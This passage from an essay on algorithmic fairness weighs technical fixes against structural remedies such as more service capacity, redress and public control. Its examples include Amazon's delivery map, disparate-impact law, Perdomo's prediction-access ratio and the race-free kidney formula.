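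If an applicant lacks skills because her school was unjustly underfunded, even a perfectly accurate test will count the effects of that injustice against her, so better data can't solve this problem.

Hellman's duty is a reason not to use Amazon's hypothetical model, though how strong a reason is debatable. The model gives an area worse service because it has few Prime members, and membership is low partly because employers and landlords discriminated against residents. Low membership is a more distant effect of injustice than Amy's risk of death, and Hellman's definition leaves unclear how direct an effect must be to count.

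The duty can also give way to other reasons. Hellman considers someone whose abusive partner was once abused. Leaving would add to the harm the partner has suffered, but the danger of staying matters more. Hellman accepts that in lending and hiring, the duty may help only applicants who fall slightly short of the usual standard. A lender would then have reason to approve someone just below its cut-off, but not someone who will almost certainly default.

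Companies might object that they can't know whether a pattern in their data came from injustice. Hellman replies that they should act on the best evidence they have, and that their reason to act becomes stronger as the link to injustice becomes more likely. This advice is sensible for a broad pattern such as the wealth gap between Black and white Americans, but much harder to apply to an individual borrower.

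*Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) proposes a rival account that wouldn't require a company to trace anyone's history. Eidelson objects to decisions that reproduce inequality along lines such as race and sex because such inequality has especially bad effects. It encourages stereotypes that lead people to invest less in their skills, concentrates disadvantage among people who depend on each other, and adds to existing stigma. These effects would follow even if an all-knowing employer always chose the best candidate.

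The two accounts lead to different conclusions about a man whose partner abuses him. For Hellman, an insurer that charges him more compounds an injustice, just as it does with Amy. Eidelson's argument gives little reason to object, because higher premiums for male victims wouldn't worsen a pattern that disadvantages men. But Eidelson's argument is easier to apply to Amazon, which could compare its map with census data without working out why each household couldn't afford Prime.

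### Whether the evidence depends on injustice

*Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) argues that Hellman's duty overlooks a moral difference between kinds of evidence. It compares two policing systems. One sends patrols to neighbourhoods with a history of crime. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city and sends officers to crimes in progress. If past injustice has concentrated crime in minority neighbourhoods, both systems will send more police there and compound the injustice, yet the cameras seem less unfair.

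The researchers explain the difference with a test:

1. Identify why the evidence predicts the outcome.
2. Decide whether that explanation involves a structural injustice.
3. If it does, imagine a similar world without the injustice.
4. Ask whether the evidence would still predict the outcome there.

Camera footage passes the test because a camera would record a crime in any society. A neighbourhood's crime history fails if it predicts crime only because segregation and lack of investment left the area poor. But a busy train station's crime history passes, because crowds would attract pickpockets even in a just society.

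If evidence fails the test, Loi and colleagues advise more caution about using it to punish people, but see an added reason to use it to help them. Suppose a hospital has a scarce drug and finds that it works badly for patients without stable housing because they miss appointments. That evidence fails the test, and the hospital should offer transport or housing help instead of refusing treatment. If the drug works badly in people with diabetes for biological reasons, the evidence passes, even if injustice caused some of the diabetes.

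Amazon's hypothetical model passes this test on both inputs, distance and Prime membership. Even in a just society, longer distances would take drivers more time, and an area with 5,000 Prime members would order more than one with 500. Hellman's duty counts against using the membership figures, but this test doesn't. The model would fail if Amazon used an area's ZIP code to predict that its residents would spend little. The researchers expect ZIP codes to stop predicting creditworthiness in a society without segregation, and the same is probably true of spending.

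The test helps developers decide which data to put in a model, as long as they know why each input works, but it is less helpful for deciding who should get a service. Refusing same-day delivery isn't a punishment the way a police search is, so it is unclear how much caution the test would require even if the evidence failed. The test also leaves out the main complaint about the map, that residents without cars or nearby shops had the most use for deliveries.

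### What a fairness measure leaves undecided

An engineer who skips these arguments and simply equalises coverage between racial groups can go wrong, for reasons Fazelpour and Lipton explain in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*. They argue that most technical work on fairness describes an ideal world, usually one in which groups have equal results, and then tries to narrow the gap between that world and the real one. This overlooks how the gap arose, who is responsible for it and what effects closing it will have.

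Suppose a city has 100,000 Black and 100,000 white residents, and Amazon's same-day delivery reaches 40,000 of the Black residents and 80,000 of the white ones. Amazon could level down by dropping 40,000 white residents, or it could add 40,000 Black residents from prosperous suburbs and still skip the poorest neighbourhoods. Either change would equalise coverage without helping the people who complained.

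Fazelpour and Lipton describe a similar result from an analysis of real applications to a graduate programme in computer science. A correction method equalised admission rates for men and women, without using applicants' sex, by favouring applicants in subfields that more women already chose, such as human-computer interaction. This left women who wanted to study machine learning, where there were fewer women, worse off.

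A fairness measure also can't show who should act. If discrimination in schools affects who gets hired, a gap in hiring may reflect the schools, the employer or both. Fazelpour and Lipton recommend starting with the complaint, investigating its causes, and then deciding who is able and obliged to change them. Amazon, for example, could hire another courier to serve the South Side even though it couldn't raise wages there.

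From the same perspective, the proofs that fairness measures conflict show that someone who controls only a model's predictions can't end every disparity at once. That limits what one lender or retailer owes, but doesn't excuse it from correcting the disparities it can. Fazelpour and Lipton offer no procedure for assigning responsibility, however, and say that doing so will require human judgement for the foreseeable future.

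### Whether companies should repair history

Narayanan believes democratic politics should settle who pays for past injustice, which is one reason to think that repairing that injustice is not a private company's job. Amazon's managers also answer to shareholders, and a company that accepts the cost alone may lose business to rivals.

Hellman can accept much of this, because she separates the duty not to compound injustice from the duties to build a fairer society and to compensate victims. An insurer needs no special authority to charge Amy the normal price, since it is only declining to add to the harm her partner did, not compensating her for it.

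This reply is less convincing when a company withholds something new. Amazon already delivered within two days to every residential ZIP code in the continental United States, so Roxbury's residents were no worse off than before same-day delivery existed. They had a stronger complaint as customers, because they paid for Prime and got less for their money than members elsewhere in Boston.

Hellman would address the problem of competition with legislation. If only one insurer charges abuse victims the normal price and spreads the cost among its customers, some may leave for a cheaper insurer. They have less reason to leave if every insurer has to do the same. Many US states have passed such laws. Legislation also answers much of the objection about authority, because elected legislators decide who pays.

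Lin and Chen also warn that relying on technology companies to solve AI bias could give a small group of people power they haven't earned, and they want the public to take part in decisions about these systems. But a company that doesn't try to correct past injustice still has to decide where to send its vans. The objection about authority supports limiting how much a company redistributes on its own initiative, but it doesn't justify ignoring the effects of the company's decisions.

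Amazon's later conduct in Washington, D.C., suggests that voluntary promises are not enough. According to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon*, in June 2022 the company secretly stopped using its own branded trucks for Prime deliveries in two ZIP codes east of the Anacostia River. About 48,000 members there continued to pay the full price. Amazon said it did this to protect its drivers. Under the test Loi and colleagues propose, reports of recent attacks on drivers would be acceptable evidence, but the area's general history of crime probably would not.

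The city sued under consumer protection law, so it didn't have to prove anything about race or the origins of poverty. In October 2026, Amazon agreed to pay $8.25 million and change its practices, according to the attorney general's statement (reproduced in Prince Of Petworth, 2026, *DC AG*). Customers will receive $7.25 million of that (Brown, 2026, *Amazon to Pay $8.25 Million*). The case was about selling people a service without telling them they wouldn't fully get it, so it doesn't establish that Amazon must deliver equally fast everywhere.

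### What a disparate-impact case requires

US law on disparate impact comes closer to addressing the moral question, because a company can be liable for a gap it didn't create or intend. The law probably wouldn't have covered Amazon's map, since the main federal provisions apply to areas such as employment and housing.

The disparate impact doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* in 1971. The power company required a high school diploma and passing scores on standardised tests for some jobs, which excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. The company hadn't created North Carolina's segregated schools, but the Supreme Court held that an employer needs sufficient justification to use a neutral-looking requirement that disproportionately excludes a racial minority. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, and the court confirmed in 2015 that it applies to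 housing.

The defendant must justify a large gap between groups, and can still lose if the person suing identifies an alternative that discriminates less. Banks et al. add that the defendant loses this way only if it refused to adopt that alternative, and that in housing cases the person suing must trace the gap to a specific policy.

These rules resemble Hellman's duty, as she points out. The harm to a disadvantaged group counts against a practice, but a good enough reason can outweigh it.

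The alternative can be a change in policy rather than another model. Duke Power's problem was its entry requirements, and the remedy was to stop using them. A landlord whose screening software rejects too many Black tenants might accept a guarantor or consider rent payments instead of a credit score. The law can therefore require a modest structural remedy as well as a technical one. The settlement over Meta's housing ads, for example, ended an advertising tool.

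### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Developers can often find an alternative because many models fit the same data about equally well. Changing the inputs, the settings or even the random starting point of training can produce a model that makes just as many mistakes, but about different people.

Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from a wealthier group, of whom 400 would repay, and 500 from a poorer group, of whom 300 would repay. The lender tests two models.

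| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, wealthier group | 420 of 500 (84%) | 375 of 500 (75%) |
| Approved, poorer group | 230 of 500 (46%) | 275 of 500 (55%) |
| Good borrowers refused, wealthier group | 20 of 400 (5%) | 50 of 400 (12.5%) |
| Good borrowers refused, poorer group | 80 of 300 (27%) | 50 of 300 (17%) |
| Loans that default, both groups | 50 | 50 |
| Correct decisions | 85% | 85% |

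If all the loans have the same size and interest rate, the lender earns the same from either model, since each approves 650 loans, of which 600 are repaid. The lender would therefore struggle to argue that its business requires the first model. But switching would still hurt some people in the wealthier group, because the second model refuses 30 more borrowers there who would have repaid.

A lender that trains only one model won't learn whether a fairer one was available. Rejected applicants can't easily find out either, because they don't have the lender's data or software. The company that builds the model can search for a fairer one most easily, which is a good reason to make the search its duty.

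The search won't usually remove the whole gap, because even a perfect model produces a gap when base rates differ. Banks et al. warn that courts have little guidance on what to do when an alternative narrows one gap but widens another. In the 1960s and 1970s, removing an arbitrary barrier often made hiring both fairer and more accurate, but those goals are more likely to conflict when a model draws on a lot of accurate data about an unequal society. However, a 2021 study by Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani, cited by Banks et al., found that the trade-off can be negligible in practice.

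### The law in late 2026

US federal policy reversed within about two years. In the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), federal agencies promised to apply existing discrimination laws to automated systems. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and to consider whether federal law could override state protections. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Only agencies could enforce that part of the rules, because the Supreme Court had already stopped private individuals from bringing disparate-impact claims under the law behind them.

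In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the government's guidance on disparate impact in employment was unconstitutional because it pressed employers to make decisions based on race. Workers can still sue, because the office can't repeal the law Congress passed in 1991, and neither this opinion nor the one it issued on credit that month binds the courts.

The greater danger to technical remedies may come from the Supreme Court. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the court ruled for firefighters who sued New Haven for discarding the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better than Black ones. In April 2026, it narrowed the use of race to correct unequal results under the Voting Rights Act. Banks et al. warn that judges could extend this reasoning to an employer that retrains a model, or gives up some accuracy, to narrow a racial gap.

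That result isn't certain. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that removing bias from a model doesn't classify anyone by race. New Haven also threw out its exam results after candidates had spent months preparing, while a developer who compares models before using any of them takes nothing away from anyone. A company probably faces less legal risk if it compares models before deployment and records its business reasons, but it can't be sure how the court would rule.

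In September 2026, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states rejected the federal view in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. The guidance calls disparate-impact liability constitutional and enforceable, and adds that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress. It creates no new duties, but it tells companies that these states will continue to enforce existing ones. An employer in Massachusetts could therefore face a state investigation if it ignores a racial gap and a federal complaint if it corrects one.

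New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Employers must publish selection rates by sex and race, but the law doesn't limit the gaps between groups or require employers to correct them. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audits from only 18. Many of the others may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software influences hiring enough to require an audit. City enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

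The European Union's AI Act puts more of the duty on builders. For high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, builders must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to prevent and reduce them. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for such uses to December 2027 at the latest. The Act does not require a particular fairness measure. It lets builders process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias, so a European lender could check for a racial gap without guessing its applicants' race from their names and addresses.

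## Structural remedies, and how to weigh and combine them with better models

A job centre that can help only a tenth of its clients will turn away people who need help, however fair and accurate its model is. It might do more good by hiring advisers than by correcting the model again. Hiring advisers is a structural remedy, as are ending pretrial detention for minor offences, giving residents a veto over the software their city uses, and compensating people wronged by an official program.

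Some of these remedies increase the supply of whatever the model is used to ration, some soften the consequences of a decision, some shift control over the system, and some offer redress for past harm.

### Supply, consequences and control

Errors in a ranking do the most damage when the resource being allocated is scarce. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, notes that over half of US public schools use early warning systems to direct limited counselling to students who may drop out. A school district could keep its current system and hire enough counsellors that students the system missed could still walk in and get help. Cost limits this remedy, and the supply of some goods, such as donated kidneys, is hard to increase even with more money.

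Other remedies make a decision matter less. Ben Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* takes an example from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin. Americans compete for admission to elite universities partly because they are one of the few routes to status and comfort. If people had more ways to live well without a degree, unequal schooling and mistakes by admissions models would do less harm. Lenders that let borrowers postpone payments apply the same idea on a smaller scale.

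Remedies that shift control let affected people help decide what a system is for and whether it should exist. *Algorithmic Reparation* (Davis, Williams and Yang, 2021) describes two American organisations that work this way. Data for Black Lives has reportedly trained former prisoners in data science so they can help reform criminal justice. The Algorithmic Justice League tested commercial face recognition for bias and campaigned with others against any police use of it.

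Without such control, the people who build a system may settle moral questions by default. Narayanan gives the example of software that allocates organs for transplant. A society might want to save as many years of life as possible, but it might also care about how patients came to need an organ. Narayanan says the software has put aims like saving years of life ahead of others, apparently without much public awareness or debate.

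Consulting people about a system gives them less power than letting them decide whether it is used. Amsterdam's Participation Council told the city to abandon its welfare model, but the city still tested it on real applicants. A veto would have stopped the test, though a council with a veto could also block a system that would have helped people.

### Redress and algorithmic reparation

Governments have made reparations for war and colonialism, and civil rights activists in the United States demand them for slavery and segregation. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) describes reparations as a commitment to acknowledge and repair a past injustice and to rebuild trust, through recognition, concrete relief and direct support.

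Davis, Williams and Yang extend the idea to software. Algorithmic reparation means designing algorithms to direct resources to people society has systematically deprived of them, and getting rid of systems that can't do this. They reject what they call algorithmic idealism, the assumption that society is basically meritocratic and that unfairness comes from prejudiced individuals and faulty statistics.

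Their main example is the hiring program that Amazon began developing in 2014. The program had no data on applicants' sex, but it learned from ten years of records in which most of the people hired were men. It marked down applicants who had attended a women's college or belonged to a women's organisation. Amazon tried to fix this, but the program kept finding other signs of applicants' sex, and the company eventually dropped the program.

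Davis and colleagues would have made gender a main variable in the hiring program instead of hiding it. The program could raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants, and perhaps lower scores for traits associated with white men. It would also adjust for combinations of traits such as race, age and disability. This draws on intersectionality, a theory with roots in law, which holds that forms of disadvantage interact, so that a Black woman, for example, can face treatment that neither Black men nor white women do. Davis and colleagues think an employer that couldn't achieve these aims should not use machine learning to hire.

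Suppose 1,000 men and 250 women apply for 125 engineering jobs. An ordinary correction that equalizes selection rates would hire 10 per cent of each group, or 100 men and 25 women. Women would get 20 per cent of the jobs, the same as their share of the applicants, so the imbalance would continue. A reparative program might instead hire 75 men and 50 women, on the theory that a company with more women in senior jobs will attract more women to apply.

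For criminal courts, Davis and colleagues suggest requiring a higher predicted risk before treating a Black defendant as high-risk. The aim would be to keep Black men out of prison, which equal error rates don't guarantee.

The most immediate objection is legal. US law generally forbids employers and courts from treating people differently by race, and forbids employers from doing so by sex, so judges would probably reject scores that openly favour one group. Davis and colleagues acknowledge this barrier and expect public resistance like that to affirmative action. They want the law to change, but employers must obey it in the meantime.

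It is also unclear why the burden should fall on individual applicants. In the example, 25 men lose jobs they would otherwise have got, although most of them did nothing to exclude women. The women who gain are today's applicants, not those whom technology companies rejected in the 1990s. Davis and colleagues reply that the legal model of reparation, with an identifiable culprit and victim, doesn't fit harms that spread through institutions and culture. They also note that some theorists, including Young, object to stretching the term "reparation" to cover such harms. Their reply explains why requiring a strict link between wrongdoer and victim would leave most structural injustice unrepaired, but not why rejected applicants should bear the burden instead of the company's shareholders or the public.

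In *Redress and worldmaking*, Zhang (2023) finds the reparative approach a compelling alternative to fairness but points out that philosophers dispute the meaning of "reparations". If reparation is compensation for a past wrong, the extra points should stop once Amazon has made up for that wrong. If it means building a more equal industry, they should continue until women no longer face the obstacles.

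Johnson (2023), in *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, argues that reweighting scores doesn't go far enough, because it wouldn't change how power and opportunity work in the technology industry. This is a fair criticism of the hiring example. Adding points to a score is a technical remedy, even if its purpose is structural, and somebody still has to choose how many points to add. Adding points also offers relief without the company admitting that it did something wrong. In their 2026 book, Davis and Williams more modestly describe algorithms as "entry points and levers" for social change.

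Redress is much easier to defend when one institution caused a measurable loss, knows who suffered it and can give back what it took. These conditions are rare in hiring, but American kidney medicine met them, as described below.

### Comparing better prediction with more places

Governments rarely have the money for every remedy, so they need a way to compare them. Perdomo proposes the prediction-access ratio:

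ratio = gain from serving more people ÷ gain from better prediction

Suppose a college with 10,000 students can tutor 200 of them. Tutoring would raise a student's exam marks by 2 points on average, but the benefit varies from student to student, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The college has a model that explains 16 per cent of this variation, and it tutors the students who the model predicts will gain most. If the benefits follow a bell curve, the average gain across all 10,000 students is:

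gain = αμ + γσh

Here α is the share of students the college tutors (0.02), μ is the average benefit (2) and σ is the standard deviation (4). The model's quality, γ, is the square root of the share of variation it explains (0.4), and h is the height of a standard bell curve at the point that cuts off the top 2 per cent (about 0.048). The first term, αμ, is what the college would achieve by choosing students at random, and the second is what the model adds.

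The college is considering whether to tutor 100 more students or to collect more data and raise the share of variation its model explains from 16 to 25 per cent.

| | Students tutored | Variation explained | Total gain in marks | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 200 | 0% | 400 | |
| Current system | 200 | 16% | 1,175 | |
| More places | 300 | 16% | 1,689 | 514 |
| Better prediction | 200 | 25% | 1,368 | 193 |

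The ratio is 514 ÷ 193, or about 2.7. The college should add places if they cost less than 2.7 times as much as the better data. If tutoring costs $500 a student, the extra places cost $50,000. They are the better choice if the data cost $30,000, but not if the data cost $10,000.

Perdomo proved that when places are scarce and people's benefits vary a lot, the ratio for small improvements of equal size is roughly γ ÷ α. The scarcer the places, the more valuable it is to add some. For the college, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.02 = 20. But that number partly reflects the units, because an increase of 0.01 in α means tutoring 50% more students, while an increase of 0.01 in γ is barely noticeable. The ratio is therefore of little use until someone adds the costs, and they should also count the loss of privacy when a college collects more data.

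The result also applies only to things that benefit most of the people who get them, so a city could not use it to justify investigating more welfare applicants.

### What the comparison found in Germany and Ethiopia

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) applied the ratio to German unemployment records to study how many of the people heading for long-term unemployment a job centre could find. The data covered 274,515 people and 553,980 periods of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015. About 15 per cent of these periods lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment.

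The researchers trained a model on people who lost their jobs in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on people who lost theirs in 2015. It explained 15 per cent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for predictions about people's lives.

With enough staff to see 10 per cent of its clients, an office using this model would find 28 per cent of those at risk. With enough staff to see 25 per cent, it would find 56 per cent. If the office had 10,000 clients, of whom 1,500 were at risk, it would find 840 of them instead of 420. To find three-quarters of those at risk, it would have to see about 40 per cent of its clients.

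The study then compared a 10-point increase in the share of clients seen with a 10-point increase in the share of variation the model explained. Seeing more clients was more useful over much of the range, especially for offices that could see very few. Better prediction was more useful for an office that chose clients at random and could already see at least a tenth of them. The researchers call prediction "a first and last-mile effort" because, in their theory, small gains in prediction are worth most when a model explains almost nothing or almost everything.

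They also tried a decision tree simple enough to print on one sheet of paper. It reduced the share of at-risk people found by only 1 to 8 per cent, depending on how many clients the office could see. An office could use this simpler model, which staff can explain to clients, and spend the savings on seeing more people.

These results are about finding people who need help. The study doesn't measure whether the extra attention gets anyone a job, and it assumes that an office does no harm by seeing someone who doesn't need help. Narayanan describes two students who are equally likely to leave college, one because of bad marks and the other to start a company with investors' money. Counselling would help the first much more, but a model that predicts only who will leave can't tell them apart.

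The choice of goal can reverse the priority. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) simulates a cash programme in Ethiopia using survey data on 4,694 households. Officials in such programmes estimate each household's poverty from a short questionnaire, so they can target only the households they have surveyed. A survey typically costs $13 and a payment $100. The simulation starts with a programme that has surveyed 20 per cent of households and can pay 5 per cent.

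They first counted how many poor households received money. Paying one more household raised this number much more than surveying one more, but cost about eight times as much. The two effects cancelled out, so the programme's existing balance between payments and surveys was about right. As its budget grew, it should have expanded both.

They then used a measure that gives more weight to the very poor. For a household that lives on w dollars a year and receives b dollars:

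value of the payment = ½ × [1 ÷ w² − 1 ÷ (w + b)²]

By this measure, $100 is worth about seven times as much to a household living on $500 a year as to one living on $1,000. The simple count treats the two households as equal if both are below the poverty line. With a measure that distinguished between them, knowing exactly who was poorest mattered more, and the best plan was to spend much of the early budget on surveys.

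An official therefore has to decide how much more the poorest households matter than others before asking a computer scientist whether to invest in data or in payments. The wider evidence doesn't provide a general answer either. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite a study of Wisconsin schools in which early warning systems could deliver much of their value without predicting individual students' risk. They also cite a study on preventing evictions in which contacting individual tenants at risk worked substantially better than targeting whole neighbourhoods.

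None of these comparisons measures gaps between racial groups or between men and women. "Better prediction" in them means smaller errors in predicting a target already chosen. In the health-care study, changing the target from spending to illness selected many more Black patients without new data or more places in the program. Although a high ratio is a good reason to stop refining an adequate model, it doesn't justify keeping a biased target.

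### Green's method and the conflict between fairness measures

The ratio takes for granted that an institution should be making the decision in the first place. Green's method, substantive algorithmic fairness, begins by questioning that. It has three steps:

1. Diagnose the inequality. Does the gap between groups reflect a social hierarchy, and does the decision make that hierarchy worse?
2. Choose a reform that would reduce the hierarchy or the harm the decision does.
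3. Ask whether an algorithm could help with that reform.

If the answer to both questions in the first step is no, Green thinks ordinary fairness methods are appropriate. Otherwise, correcting the decision won't be enough.

Green divides the reforms in the second step into relational and structural ones. Relational reforms change how people treat one another. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives the example of people shunned for their looks. The state could pay for plastic surgery, which might help some of them but would endorse the prejudice. It would be better for people to stop treating looks as a measure of worth. Structural reforms, in Green's narrower sense, reduce the number of harmful decisions or the damage each one does.

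Green applies the method to the risk scores that courts use in bail decisions. The diagnosis is that Black defendants have higher recorded rates of reoffending partly because of segregation, poor schools and discriminatory policing, and that jail then makes their lives worse. Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, courts using them would jail a larger share of Black defendants than of other defendants.

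A relational reform would reduce the causes of crime by improving access to education, welfare and affordable housing, and would repeal laws that criminalise minor conduct. A structural reform would mean detaining far fewer people, or responding to high risk with support instead of jail. Algorithms could still be useful, but not for scoring defendants. Several states have used them to clear criminal records faster, and statistical analyses helped campaigners show that New York's stop-and-frisk searches discriminated against minorities.

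Green claims that this approach escapes the "impossibility of fairness", the proof that no imperfect model can satisfy every fairness measure when base rates differ between groups. The claim is partly right, and how much of it holds depends on the reform.

If a court stops jailing people accused of minor offences, the conflict disappears for them because the court no longer makes predictions about them. But it must still decide whether to jail people accused of serious violence, and the conflict remains if base rates differ between groups of those defendants. Equal base rates would end the conflict everywhere, but achieving them through better schools and housing could take a generation.

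Replacing punishment with support also reduces the harm done by a tool's errors. Suppose unequal base rates lead a tool to wrongly flag 30 per cent of the people in one group who would not be rearrested and 13 per cent in the other, the same false positive rates as in the earlier lending example. That difference is a serious injustice if a flag leads to jail, but a wrong flag does little harm if it leads to an offer of housing or drug treatment that people can refuse.

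The county still can't equalise one measure, but it can now accept that difference, though only if there is enough support for everyone who is flagged. If the tool flags 800 people and the county has only 400 places, each place given to someone who doesn't need it is unavailable to someone who does, and the difference in wrong flags matters again. Green's structural reform then depends on adding places.

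Green acknowledges that the mathematical conflict still holds for decisions about individuals. He argues that governments have options besides choosing between two flawed measures, which is a valuable point but a smaller one than the "escape" in his title suggests.

The method is also less helpful for deciding which reform to try first. Green says it offers no precise roadmap and that computer scientists should not answer its questions alone. Green's later book, *Algorithmic Realism*, gives data scientists a step-by-step guide to working for social justice. But a county that has chosen to build more housing will still have defendants in court tomorrow. Unless it releases them all, a judge will use some standard to decide who goes to jail, and the county will need fairness measures to find out whom that standard hurts.

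### The kidney formula

American kidney medicine combined a technical remedy with redress. Doctors usually estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. Two widely used formulas, published in 1999 and 2009, raised the estimate for Black patients by 21 and 16 per cent respectively. Their developers had found that Black study participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same kidney function.

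The adjustment could delay a transplant. Patients who are not yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below, and waiting time strongly affects who gets a kidney from a deceased donor. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient of the same age and sex have identical blood tests, and the 2009 formula gives both of them 18 before any adjustment for race. The white patient could start to build up waiting time, but the Black patient's result would become 18 × 1.16 = 20.9, so that patient could not start until the disease got worse.

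In September 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula that does not include race. In June 2022, the board of the national transplant network voted to bar hospitals from using race-based formulas when they list patients, and the rule took effect in July.

This corrected the model for new patients, but people already in the queue had lost time. A second policy, effective January 5, 2023, gave hospitals a year to identify Black candidates who would have qualified earlier under a race-neutral formula and to apply for credit for the lost time. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 candidates had gained an average of about two years of waiting time, and that more than 2,800 of them had since received a transplant.

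That second figure includes some people who would have reached the front of the queue anyway, so it doesn't measure how many transplants the policy caused. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare these people with similar candidates who gained no time. The policy also didn't increase the supply of kidneys, so when one patient moved up the queue, others moved down.

Even so, this redress avoids most of the objections to reparation in hiring. The patients were identifiable, the same transplant system had caused their delay, and hospitals could use old blood tests to calculate how many days they had lost. Candidates who moved down the queue lost an advantage they had gained only because a formula had delayed other people.

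The policy left much inequality in place. It could help only people registered for a transplant, so it did nothing for patients who had died waiting or whose doctors had never referred them. Black Americans still develop kidney failure far more often than white Americans and are less likely to get a kidney from a living donor. The new formula also tends to slightly underestimate kidney function in Black patients and slightly overestimate it in others. Reducing the remaining gaps would require better prevention, earlier referral and more donors.

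### What should come first

Some scholars would start with structural remedies. Rashida Richardson wants to begin with the root cause of injustice, and Green would choose the reform before considering an algorithm. Narayanan thinks broken institutions need reform movements of their own, though he says those that exist have had mixed success. Davis and Williams would put repair ahead of fairness.

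Putting structural remedies first is right when using even the best possible model would be wrong, as when a court jails people for crimes they might commit. It also makes sense when an adequate model is used to ration something far too scarce, such as appointments at a job centre that can see only a few of its clients. In either case, the reform has to be achievable. A city that keeps a biased system running while it waits for national housing policy to change is doing nothing to remedy the bias.

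Other scholars want both kinds of remedy at once. Chen and colleagues call them complementary, and Kasirzadeh says much the same about distributive and structural justice. Combining the remedies is usually right when they need different people and money. For example, a hospital's software supplier can change a model's target variable while the hospital raises funds for more nurses. Combining them is also right when each makes the other more useful. Perdomo found that the efficient number of places in a programme rises with the quality of its model, so a programme that improves its predictions has more reason to expand.

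If both remedies draw on the same budget, however, the agency has to compare what each would achieve for the money instead of simply choosing both. The Ethiopian results suggest that it should do so under more than one definition of success. The case for pursuing both is also weaker if a company can use the correction as an excuse to refuse the reform. A regulator could make its approval of the corrected model depend on progress with the reform.

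Hardly anyone argues that technical remedies should generally come first, but some researchers have put them first in particular cases. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to change the health-care program's target without waiting for equal access to care. Even Green accepts that individual remedies may be necessary where social norms are slow to change.

Fixing the model first is right when the fault lies in the model, people are being harmed now, and the institution will keep using the system regardless. The developer should also be able to test the correction on the people it will affect and to undo it. Amsterdam ran a pilot before letting its corrected model replace the existing process, and so discovered that the model was still biased.
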